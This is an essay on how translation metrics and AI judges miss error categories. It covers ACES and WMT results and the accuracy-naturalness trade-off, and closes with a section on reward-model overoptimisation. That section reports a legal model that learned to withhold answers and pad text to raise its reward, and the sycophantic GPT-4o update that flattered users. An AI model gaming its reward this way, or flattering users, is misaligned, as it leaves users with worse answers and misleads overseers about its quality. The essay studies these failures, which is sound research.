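The largest version, XXL, beats the original in four categories and loses to it in six. It is much better at recognising untranslated text but worse at detecting a wrong language, additions and missing punctuation. These versions differ in more than size, because the original uses a different base model from XL and XXL. XL and XXL are easier to compare with each other because their base models belong to the same family. XXL does better than XL in five categories, worse in three and the same in two.

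Cometoid22 shows the effect of more training data. Its developers trained it to imitate COMET's scores without seeing a reference, and entered three versions, with data up to 2021, 2022 and 2023. The second version was better than the first in three categories, worse in five and the same in two, yet its total rose from 10.41 to 10.53. A small gain in the total is therefore poor evidence that a metric has improved in almost every category. The third version did improve on the second in every category except punctuation, and its total rose to 11.93.

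### Differences within a category

A category score is also an average, so it can hide uneven results just as a total score can. The mistranslation category in ACES, for example, contains three groups of errors. Discourse errors concern pronouns and connecting words such as "while". Hallucinations, as Moghe and colleagues use the term, include wrong numbers, dates, names and units, as well as nonsense words. The third group contains all other mistranslations, such as idioms translated word for word.

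In 2022 each group had a different leader. A reference-only version of UniTE led on discourse with 0.776, MetricX XXL (MQM) on hallucinations with 0.713, and CometKiwi on the rest with 0.637. CometKiwi also led the category as a whole, but scored only 0.493 on hallucinations. A developer mainly worried about wrong numbers and names would therefore have done better to look at the hallucination scores. In 2023 each group again had a different leader.

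An even narrower set of items tests the English word "since", which can mean "because" or "from the time that". The French or German source shows which meaning is correct, but the reference doesn't. Each item has two translations, one with "because" and one with "from the time". Amrhein and colleagues report that the reference-based metric MetricX-23 got all 106 items right when the meaning was temporal and all 106 wrong when it was causal. Its average over the two groups is exactly 0, the same as for a metric that guesses at random, although it always favoured "from the time", whatever the source meant.

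The same metric had a similar problem with the female baker and other items about occupations. For stereotypically male occupations, it was right in about 93 per cent of cases when the person was a man but in only about 7 per cent when the person was a woman. CometKiwi, which uses the source, by contrast got over 99 per cent of the items about women right but only 41 per cent of those about men in stereotypically female occupations. A user who wanted to avoid gender bias would need all four results (women and men, with and without the stereotype), because a metric that simply scores "female" higher could still have a good average.

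### Other tests

Moghe and colleagues describe another challenge set, DEMETR, which has 31,000 examples, all checked by people. It covers 35 kinds of error in translation into English from ten languages. As in ACES, the results varied considerably from one kind of error to another, often with no clear winner. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from doubtful items in ACES.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tests metrics on texts quite unlike the Wikipedia sentences that make up much of ACES, focusing on kinds of error that matter to scholars. Neural metrics did much better than metrics based on matching words, but their results were uneven across error categories, and no single metric reliably covered all of them. They were least reliable on subtle differences of meaning, which matter most in scholarly work.

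Metrics can also rank differently on different tasks that use the same sentences. On the version of ACES with marked errors, Moghe and colleagues tested several metrics both at finding the wrong words and at choosing the better translation. For the second task, they treated the translation with fewer or less serious reported errors as the metric's choice. COMET had the best F1 score for finding the wrong words, 26.9, but its ACES-Score by this method was −4.3. GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4, had an F1 score of only 8.7 but an ACES-Score of 8.8. The comparison is somewhat unfair to COMET, which wasn't trained to mark errors. The researchers had to derive the marks from its internal representations of the words, which didn't show how serious each error was.

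Summaries, like translations, can contain different kinds of error, such as a wrong name or a claim that isn't in the article. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) introduced FRANK, a benchmark that sorts these errors into categories, and found that metrics of factual accuracy had different strengths and weaknesses. Tang and colleagues (2023) combined nine existing datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and concluded that no metric was best in all settings or for all types of error. They also found that much of the recent progress in these metrics was on summaries written by older systems. Both studies are several years old, so they support the general pattern but don't show how well current language models detect factual errors in summaries.

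### The first language-model judges

Language models did badly on ACES when researchers first used them as judges. GEMBA-MQM scored a total of 6.4 in the 2023 contest and led no category. Its best category was overtranslation, where it scored 0.466. Moghe and colleagues also prompted three models themselves. With a reference translation, GEMBA-DA's total was −0.02, Llama 2's was −16.9, and that of a small model called Flan-Alpaca was −13.2, all below chrF's 3.7. Without a reference, GEMBA-DA fell to −12.0 and Flan-Alpaca to −23.1.

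These totals exaggerate how bad the judges were, because ties count as mistakes. When a model's answer contained no number, Moghe and colleagues recorded a score of 0, so two such answers for the same pair would tie. When they reran GEMBA-MQM with different error weights, its total rose from 6.4 to 8.8. They suggest that either the new weights or a change in the underlying GPT-4 model could explain the difference.

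Even this weak judge had one strength. It improved more than any other metric when the source contained the information needed to choose the right translation. Some ACES items concern sentences such as "The air in the house was cooler than in the apartment", to which both translations add a reason. One says the air conditioner in the apartment was broken, which makes sense, and the other says the one in the house was. Amrhein and colleagues compared how often each metric chose correctly with and without the reason in the source. GEMBA-MQM's tau-like score rose by 1.107 when the reason was there, the equivalent of 55 more correct pairs in every 100. The next largest rise was CometKiwi's, at 0.454. Ties may account for part of the difference here as well. Without the reason in the source, both translations contain an unsupported addition, so a judge that counts errors might give them the same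 score.

All these models are long out of date. GEMBA-DA used a predecessor of GPT-4, and the version of Llama 2 had only 7 billion parameters. Their results are a useful record of how one family of metrics started out, but they shouldn't count against current judges.

### The surprise of 2025

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested how well 48 metrics and judges ranked whole translation systems across 16 language pairs. Strong large language models came top on soft pairwise accuracy, which is higher the closer a metric's confidence that one system is better than another is to the confidence that human ratings justify. If the human ratings justify 95 per cent confidence that system A is better and the metric's scores justify 60 per cent, the metric gets 0.65 out of 1 for that pair.

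The ranking for single segments was completely different. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, all older baselines, made up the top three groups, ahead of the language-model judges and the trained metrics that had done well in recent years. (YiSi-1, like BERTScore, compares the meanings of words in the output and the reference.) Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

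The three baselines all compare the output with a reference, and none of them learned from human ratings. References may have been especially useful at WMT25, where professional translators wrote them from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The organisers also picked texts that were hard to translate, and a judge that can't translate a passage well may have trouble noticing errors in a translation of it. But access to a reference can't be the only reason the baselines ranked higher than COMET, because COMET uses one too.

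The three baselines may have succeeded partly because they hadn't learned from human ratings, for two reasons. First, the contest gave every language the same weight, including languages such as Bhojpuri for which few human ratings exist. A trained metric may handle these languages badly, whereas chrF can match characters in any of them. Second, developers had been tuning translation systems to the trained metrics, which may have made those metrics worse at comparing the systems' output. chrF would have been less affected because fewer developers were tuning to it. The evidence from the translation contests fits this explanation, but it doesn't rule out the others.

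The choice of test items may also have helped chrF. To save effort, the organisers collected human ratings only for the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, and they used chrF to measure the differences. This favours texts whose translations vary in wording, which is what chrF detects. A test on a random half of the texts would show how much this mattered.

chrF's success in 2025 doesn't contradict its results on ACES, where many items make the reference misleading. Its rank in the contest reflects how often such cases occur in the test data as well as how it handles them.

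The other parts of the 2025 contest showed that detecting errors remained difficult. Metrics and judges did much worse than people at marking the wrong words and rating how serious each error was, and their results varied widely between languages. The challenge sets showed that the automatic evaluators could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, and that they had systematic gender bias. Their scores were also unstable on very poor translations and other unusual cases, and agreed poorly with human judgements for languages with little training data.

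### Where things stood in late 2026

Language-model judges now lead broadly in overall agreement with people, on both single segments and whole systems, according to the Hunyuan team's summary of the 2026 metrics contest. In 2025, their advantage didn't extend to single segments.

The two years aren't directly comparable, though, because the contest had changed. WMT (2026) warned participants that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that the organisers had selected and reviewed automatically. A metric that relies on matching the reference may do worse with such references and may favour the systems that produced them. The human scores came from a new method, contrastive Error Span Annotation, in which annotators evaluate several translations of the same text at once. Both changes could have affected chrF's rank relative to the judges.

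The leading judges no longer have to be the largest models. Lavie and colleagues subtitled their report on the 2026 contest "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues obtained a similar result in *CompactQE* with open models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. From a single prompt, each model produced a score, a list of errors by type, suggested corrections and a revised translation. The scores agreed with human rankings of systems better than scores from traditional neural metrics and from models trained specially for the task.

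A judge that lists errors by type is easier to check category by category than one that produces only a number. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that keeps the cost down by asking GPT-5.4 only for a score, with no errors or reasons. Garland and Berger chose the prompt mainly by how well its scores separated good translations from bad ones in earlier contest data. This is a single overall measure, so a prompt could do well on it and still miss a rare type of error.

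Garland and Berger had no human ratings for Northern Sámi, a language neither of them speaks, so they made a test from 2,000 segments. They left half unchanged and damaged the rest with random omissions, added words, punctuation errors and pieces of untranslated source text. They warn that this is no substitute for real data. The test contains only errors that a program can make without knowing the language, so a judge could pass it and still accept a fluent mistranslation.

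Several new challenge sets and audits at the 2026 conference deal with gaps that earlier sets had found. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested metrics for gender bias across occupations. Silchenko examined whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently, and registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. On ACES in 2022, the average score was 0.713 for omissions but only 0.290 for additions, although many items in both categories differ by just one phrase. Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul studied characters that are deleted by a metric's tokeniser, which splits text into the units that a model reads. If the tokeniser deletes a character, the metric can't detect an error in it.

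Overall scores can't show whether the leading judges have any of these gaps, so researchers would have to test the judges on each category separately.

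## Could any metric win every category?

No metric led every ACES category in 2022 or 2023, but that doesn't mean none could. Some failures come from what a metric receives as input, so training can't remove them. Others come from how developers built and trained the metric, and a later version may not have them. A theorem about translation systems with two competing aims is easy to mistake for a proof that every metric must miss something.

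### Two limits that training can't remove

Two versions of the item about the baker have the same reference, "The manager fired the baker." In one, the German source has *Bäckerin*, so "female baker" is right. In the other, it has *Bäcker*, which refers to a man, so "male baker" is right. A metric that receives only the reference and the output doesn't receive the German word that distinguishes the two versions.

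The metric never receives the German, so its inputs are the same for both items. On both, it therefore gives the "female baker" translation the same score, *f*, and the "male baker" translation the same score, *m*.

| Scores | Item with *Bäckerin* | Item with *Bäcker* | Tau-like score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* is higher | correct | incorrect | 0 |
| *m* is higher | incorrect | correct | 0 |
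| *f* = *m* | incorrect (tie) | incorrect (tie) | −1 |

The best possible tau-like score is therefore 0. The same limit applies to a larger set of such mirrored pairs, because the metric gets at most one item right per pair. Randomness doesn't help on average, because a metric that scores "female baker" higher with probability *p* gets the *Bäckerin* item right with probability *p* and the *Bäcker* item right with probability at most 1 − *p*.

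The results on ACES match this closely. BERTScore, which uses only the reference, scored −0.434 on the items where "since" means "because" and 0.434 on those where it means "from the time that". For stereotypically male occupations, it scored −0.614 when the person was a woman and 0.618 when the person was a man. These two scores probably differ slightly in size because a few items aren't exact mirror images. Moghe and colleagues report that BERTScore averaged −0.001 across all eight groups of items that can't be decided without the source.

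A reference-free metric also can't check whether a translation is in the language the user wants unless that language is specified in its input. Suppose an English sentence has one correct translation into Spanish and another into Catalan. The Spanish translation is better for a user who asked for Spanish, and the Catalan one for a user who asked for Catalan. The metric receives the same source and translations in both cases, so it computes the same two scores and gets at most one case right. Its tau-like score on such pairs therefore can't exceed 0. This limit matters in practice because most of the multilingual models inside these metrics don't receive an explicit language label.

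In ACES's wrong-language items, the good translation always comes from a machine and the incorrect one from a professional, so ACES has no exact mirrored pairs of this kind. A reference-free metric can therefore score above 0 on these items, as XLsimQE did in 2023 with 0.307. It can also score well below 0 if it rewards the professional's better wording.

A metric that receives the source, the reference and the target language has neither limit. The two baker items differ in their source, and the two language items differ in their label, so the metric can score the same translation differently in each. For the baker items, it would be enough to subtract a point for "male baker" if the source has *Bäckerin*, and for "female baker" if it has *Bäcker*. For the language items, a language-identification program could compare the output's language with the label.

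A metric could get a perfect score on any fixed test set, as long as no two items have the same inputs and opposite answers. A lookup table of the better translation for each item would do it. Such a table would be useless on new text, but it shows that the ten ACES categories don't contradict one another, so a metric can get omissions right without getting numbers wrong.

The same reasoning does apply whenever the input lacks the deciding fact. If an English document says in its first paragraph that the baker is a woman, a metric that scores only the third paragraph can't determine whether the German translation should use *Bäcker* or *Bäckerin*. The remedy is again to give the metric the missing text.

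### Metrics that have the source but make little use of it

Access to the source makes a good result possible but doesn't guarantee it. The table shows average results on the eight groups of items that can be decided only by checking the source.

| Metric | Compares the output with | Average tau-like score | Average share of pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | reference | −0.001 | 50% |
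| COMET (2022) | source and reference | 0.333 | 67% |
| xCOMET-Ensemble | source and reference | 0.522 | 76% |
| CometKiwi | source | 0.557 | 78% |
| xCOMET-QE-Ensemble | source | 0.662 | 83% |

The reference-free version of xCOMET did better than the version with a reference, even though the reference is ambiguous, not wrong. This is probably because the reference settles most comparisons in ordinary training data, so a metric learns to rely on it and gains little by learning what *-in* means. Even xCOMET-QE-Ensemble got only about 40 per cent of pairs right when "since" meant "because".

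The experiments on marking errors support the same conclusion. Moghe and colleagues tried to find the wrong words in a translation by comparing COMET's internal representation of each word with its representations of the source, the reference or both. The F1 score was 26.2 with the reference alone and 26.9 with both, but only 4.0 with the source alone, so the source representations evidently contributed very little.

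### Overlap, embeddings and rare errors

Metrics can also fail when they have all the information they need. One cause is that they tend to reward outputs that share words with the reference. Moghe and colleagues tested this with incorrect translations that reuse most of the reference's words but change the meaning, such as changing "alternative metal with industrial metal influences" to "industrial metal with alternative metal influences". Reference-based metrics averaged 0.05 on these items, barely better than guessing, while reference-free metrics averaged 0.24. Results varied widely within both groups.

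The items with wrong names and numbers at three levels of difficulty gave a similar result. Reference-based and reference-free metrics both did worse at the harder levels, where the incorrect translation copies most of the reference, but the reference-based metrics' scores fell much more steeply. Reference-free metrics don't receive the reference, so their smaller fall probably comes from the growing difference in wording between the two translations. In either case, the correct name is in the input, so training on more paraphrases could plausibly reduce the problem.

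Embeddings cause a second group of failures by placing related words close together. BERTScore scored −0.110 on overtranslation and −0.190 on undertranslation. Moghe and colleagues suspect that its embeddings of a word and a broader or narrower term, such as "car" and "vehicle", are too similar. Word overlap, which caused chrF to fail on the same items, probably contributes too.

Multilingual models can have the same problem with whole languages. They often learn similar embeddings for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. This lets a metric compare a German source with an English output, but the embeddings may not distinguish the two languages. A metric that measured only similarity to the source would give an exact copy of it the maximum score, so its tau-like score on copied sentences would be −1. Some reference-free metrics came close to −1 because they almost always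 scored the copy above the translation. But CometKiwi, which is also reference-free, did well on the same items, so a metric can avoid this error without a reference.

A reference usually prevents this mistake because the correct translation shares its language and many of its words. It helps less when the incorrect translation is in a related language, such as Marathi instead of Hindi, where names may look identical. In 2023 xCOMET-Ensemble got about 29 per cent of the wrong-language pairs right, whereas chrF got 85 per cent. The reference therefore contains enough information to judge most of these pairs correctly, but xCOMET-Ensemble failed to use it despite being far more sophisticated than chrF.

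Human ratings are a third likely cause. A trained metric learns to predict ratings of ordinary translations, so an error that is rare in them barely affects how well its predictions fit. Suppose one translation in 1,000 is in the wrong language, and a metric overrates each of these by 50 points out of 100. This adds 50²/1,000, or 2.5, to its average squared error. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, as those from the Hunyuan team's annotators did, that noise alone adds 15.6², or about 243. Learning to recognise the wrong language would therefore reduce the average squared error by only about 1 per cent.

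The ACES analyses don't count how often each error appears in the training ratings, so they can't directly test this explanation. But versions of MetricX that differed mainly in their training ratings show that the choice of ratings can change how well a metric performs in each category. Developers could add artificial examples of rare errors to the training data, or give those errors more weight.

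### The trade-off between distortion and perception

The theorem about competing aims began with image restoration, the repair of blurred or noisy images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) separates two goals of this work. Distortion is the average difference between repaired images and their originals. Perceptual quality is how closely repaired images, as a group, resemble natural images, regardless of the originals. If the two groups have the same distribution, even an ideal observer judging whether an image is repaired or natural will be right only half the time.

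A single pixel shows the conflict. Suppose it was originally black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the damage has destroyed all evidence of which. Guessing grey (0.5) gives the lowest average squared error, 0.25. But the original is never grey, so an observer can spot the repair immediately. A program that picks black or white at random produces a perfectly realistic mix but is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5.

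The error doubled in this example, which is the worst possible case. Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. They also prove two results about distortion measures in general:

- The best attainable perceptual quality can only improve or stay the same as the permitted distortion increases. For most ways of measuring the gap between the two groups, the trade-off is also steepest at the extremes, so a program with very low distortion must give up a lot of perceptual quality for a small further gain.
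- Suppose the damage destroys information and exactly one method minimises distortion. Even if that method's outputs happen to match natural images perfectly, some arbitrarily small change in the data will break the match.

The second result is needed to show a conflict, because the first would also be true if the best attainable quality were the same at every level of distortion. If several methods minimise distortion equally well, Blau and Michaeli prove only that at least one of them fails to match natural images.

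They then compared 16 programs that enlarge images, using six measures of distortion and an automatic estimate of perceptual quality. No program came close to combining the lowest distortion with the best perceptual quality. Among the programs nearest to that ideal, those with lower distortion had worse perceptual quality, whichever of the six measures was used. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes later research that extends the theory to compression, where the amount of data is a third quantity.

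### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to translation. Its example is "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", where "Lehrerin" has the same feminine ending as the word for the baker. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the teacher's gender, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps the gender but sounds odd.

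Their definition of accuracy covers any measure Δ that compares the output with the source, the reference or both, with lower values for a closer match in meaning. The accuracy of a translation system *Q* is the negative of its average value:

A(*Q*) = −E[Δ(source, reference, output)]

Naturalness is a property of all the system's outputs together, and the theory has no such thing as the naturalness of a single sentence. If *Q*ᵧ is the distribution of the system's outputs, *R*ᵧ is the distribution of ordinary text in the target language, and *D* is a measure of the difference between two distributions, then

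N(*Q*) = −*D*(*Q*ᵧ, *R*ᵧ)

A perfectly natural system has *N* = 0, meaning no critic could reliably distinguish a collection of its translations from text that people wrote in the target language. The function A(*N*) is the highest accuracy any system can reach if its naturalness must be at least *N*.

Flamich and colleagues prove that A(*N*) never rises as *N* rises, and that it is concave if *D* is convex in its first argument. It never rises because a stricter naturalness requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from, so the best accuracy among them can't increase. To prove concavity, they take the best systems at two levels of naturalness and pick between them at random for each sentence. The mixture's accuracy is the weighted average of the two systems' accuracies, and because *D* is convex, its naturalness is at least the weighted average of theirs. The curve therefore can't dip below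 a straight line between any two of its points.

Suppose people translate "Danke" as "Thanks" 70 per cent of the time and as "Thank you" 30 per cent of the time, and the two phrases occur in the same proportions in ordinary English. An accuracy measure gives a translation 1 point if it matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. A second measure, distance from the human mix, is the difference between the system's share of "Thanks" and the human share.

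| System's share of "Thanks" | Accuracy | Distance from the human mix |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 85% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0 |

The most accurate system always writes "Thanks". Each of its translations is good English, but a reader of the whole collection could notice that "Thank you" never appears. For the collection to sound natural as a whole, the system must score 0.12 points lower on accuracy.

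This conflict disappears if the measure gives both versions full marks. Every system in the table then has an accuracy of 1, and the one that copies the human mix is also perfectly natural. The theorem allows this because a flat line is concave and never rises. Flamich and colleagues therefore need a further argument to show that a conflict exists.

They argue that the most accurate system produces a particular distribution of outputs, and that the system is perfectly natural only if *R*ᵧ is exactly that distribution. They insist that *R*ᵧ must not depend on the source language or the translation data, because otherwise the standard for natural English would change depending on whether a text came from German or Japanese. Under this condition, they consider an exact match "exceedingly unlikely in practice". A companion theorem covers the case where human translations do set the standard.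 In that case, if the source can be translated in more than one way, no accuracy measure can guarantee a match that survives small changes in the data.

The argument is convincing against an exact match, but that is a very strict standard, and a system could miss it by an amount no reader would notice. How much the conflict matters has to be measured, because the argument gives no estimate of its severity. Flamich and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the conflict to be mild for close language pairs such as Spanish and Catalan and greater for distant ones such as German and Japanese.

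### How large the conflict is

To estimate the curve, Flamich and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT24 test set. They measured accuracy with chrF or COMET, and naturalness by how predictable each translation was to a small language model, Gemma 2. For each sentence, they picked the candidate with the highest weighted sum of the two scores, and repeated this with many different weights. The resulting curves sloped downwards and were concave, as the theorem predicts.

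That shape is weak evidence, however, because choosing by a weighted sum always produces it. The slope is more informative, since it shows how much accuracy these candidates lose for each gain in predictability. But predictability is a crude measure of naturalness, because a system could score well by repeating bland phrases.

Ratings by human experts are more persuasive. Flamich and colleagues divided the errors that experts had marked at WMT24 into accuracy errors, such as omissions, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar or awkward style. Among weaker systems, better accuracy went with better fluency. Among the strongest, better accuracy tended to go with worse fluency, especially from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's system, which had led the automatic ranking, was strong on accuracy but weaker on fluency, as we would expect if tuning on COMET had improved accuracy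 but reduced fluency. Some of this reversal is unavoidable, though, because among systems that no other system beats on both counts, the more accurate of any two must be the less fluent.

*The Art of Asking* (2025) provides a small independent example. Researchers rewrote machine-translated prompts in 12 languages to make them sound more natural. The average score from a reference-free version of xCOMET fell in seven languages, most in Czech (from 86.2 to 83.3). It rose most in Basque (from 62.5 to 65.4), where the original translations had scored lowest. This fits the idea that poor translations can become more natural and more accurate at once, but each average covers only 100 prompts, and a lower score doesn't prove that a prompt's meaning got worse.

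The conflict also limits how well a metric can rank translation systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' accuracy and fluency ratings in five WMT datasets. In 26 to 33 per cent of system pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. In the 2023 Chinese–English data, this was true of 35 of the 105 pairs. A metric that ranked every pair correctly for accuracy would therefore agree with the fluency ranking on only 70 pairs, or 67 per cent. Even a metric that detected every error would have this limit, because a single number can't put two systems in both orders. A metric that reported accuracy and fluency separately would not.

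Which metric looks best overall also depends on the systems in the test. The experts' total score adds the penalties for both kinds of error, so whichever kind varies more between systems affects the ranking more. In these datasets the average variance was 0.36 for accuracy and 0.12 for fluency. The total ranking agreed with the accuracy ranking on 96 per cent of pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76 per cent, so metrics that concentrate on accuracy have an advantage. Part of the imbalance may reflect experts' belief that accuracy errors are more serious, but Shayegh and colleagues show that part of it comes from which systems happened to be tested.

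Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, propose letting evaluators set this balance themselves. They define it as

β = accuracy variance / (accuracy variance + fluency variance)

By this formula, β was about 0.9 in the 2023 Chinese–English data and about 0.7 in the 2024 English–German data. Their method gives some systems more weight than others to reach a chosen β, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. Someone evaluating legal translations could choose a high β, and someone evaluating translated novels could choose a lower one. No β is right for every purpose, so there may be no single best metric even when everyone agrees about the errors.

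### What the theorem leaves open

Flamich and colleagues conclude that no metric, when optimised, yields a system that is both accurate and perfectly natural. Like the omitted-attributes theorem, this result concerns what a system gives up to raise its score on a given metric. It does not rule out a metric that chooses the better translation in every ACES pair, including the pairs that test punctuation. A system that maximised such a metric's score might write "Thanks" too often, even though the metric had not missed an error in any of the pairs.

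No metric tested on ACES in 2022 and 2023 won every category, but this doesn't prove that none could. The proofs rule out success only for metrics that lack a necessary input, designs such as those that measure only similarity to the source, and single scores that must serve two conflicting aims. A metric that received the source, the reference and the target language could in principle lead all ten categories, though nobody has yet shown that one does.

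## Does the same gap appear in AI judges, reward models and coding benchmarks?

Developers outside translation also rely on scores that miss some kinds of error. Some of the evidence that optimising such a score does harm is stronger than the evidence from the translation contests. Studies of reward models and a legal model compared the same system before and after optimisation, and found that quality fell while the score rose. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is a less controlled example from a widely used product. Studies of LLM judges and coding benchmarks mostly show that the scores are incomplete, not that training on them made anything worse.

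### Overoptimising a reward model

Researchers would need fresh human ratings at every stage of training to find out when optimising a reward model's predictions of human preference stops helping, and those ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

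They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, with *n* answers ranked by proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-*n* this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score *R* follows these curves:

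- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.18 for the best of 100, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would see it rise throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to 60,000.

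Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising that distance had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn this result may depend on their settings.

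Normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because with such noise the expected gold score would keep rising, as in the regressional example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those used to train the proxy.

Unlike the translation contests, this experiment followed the same system as optimisation increased, so it shows that too much optimisation caused harm. But the gold model is only a stand-in for people, and the experiment can't detect when the two disagree about an answer. The curves also don't show which kinds of mistake became more common.

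Later work confirms the rise and fall in training methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

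The 2022 experiment left open how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted divergence from the starting model. They derive this from a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. They then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

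Because of the logarithm, extra data gives surprisingly little protection. A developer who collects a million comparisons instead of a thousand doubles log *M*, which raises the limit on the gain by only 41 per cent. Even to get that much, the developer must also let the model move further from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing *K* in step with log *M*. Slower growth in *K* wastes some of the data, and faster growth risks overoptimising.

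### A legal model that stopped answering

A reward model's weaknesses are hard to inspect, so it can be difficult to tell what an optimised system gave up. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a much simpler reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward didn't depend on whether the response gave a correct answer, or any answer.

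| Result on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those with an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from missing answers. When the trained model answered, it was right more often than before, but that is based on only about 35 answers. In a smaller test it answered five questions and got one right, so we can't tell whether training damaged its legal reasoning.

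Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention. They prove that never answering is an optimal way to raise such a reward if the model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer. But judging by their training logs, many answers may simply have been cut off. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the answer had to come at the end. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, because the reward kept increasing with length even past the limit. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet separate the two explanations, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

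Either way, this is the clearest example of optimisation harming something that the score left out. It closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a robot lowers attributes the score omits to free resources for those it includes. Here the resource is the 256 tokens. A final answer uses a few of them and earns no reward, so training replaces it with text that earns one. The researchers deliberately chose a bad reward, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice.

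A second score, viewed alone, could also have hidden that the model had almost stopped answering. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked what they call the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The figures in the table imply that this score averaged 0.10 on the 320 test questions before training and about 0.03 afterwards. It barely changed because the number of wrong answers fell by nearly as much as the number of right ones.

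### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

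An invented example shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 20 per cent, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If they have a weight of 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, so training encourages flattery even though neither signal has changed.

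Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it.

The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so a model that had learned to please users in training would tend to do well in the trial too. A test of questions where the honest answer is unwelcome would have been more informative. The WMT24 evaluation also shared a bias with the optimisation, because the organisers ranked Unbabel's system with COMET, the metric Unbabel had used to choose its translations.

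In this case, an omitted category got worse and nobody was measuring it, two problems that the translation evidence mostly shows separately. But the case is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments are. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company published no measurements of sycophancy before and after, so we don't know how much of the change came from the new reward.

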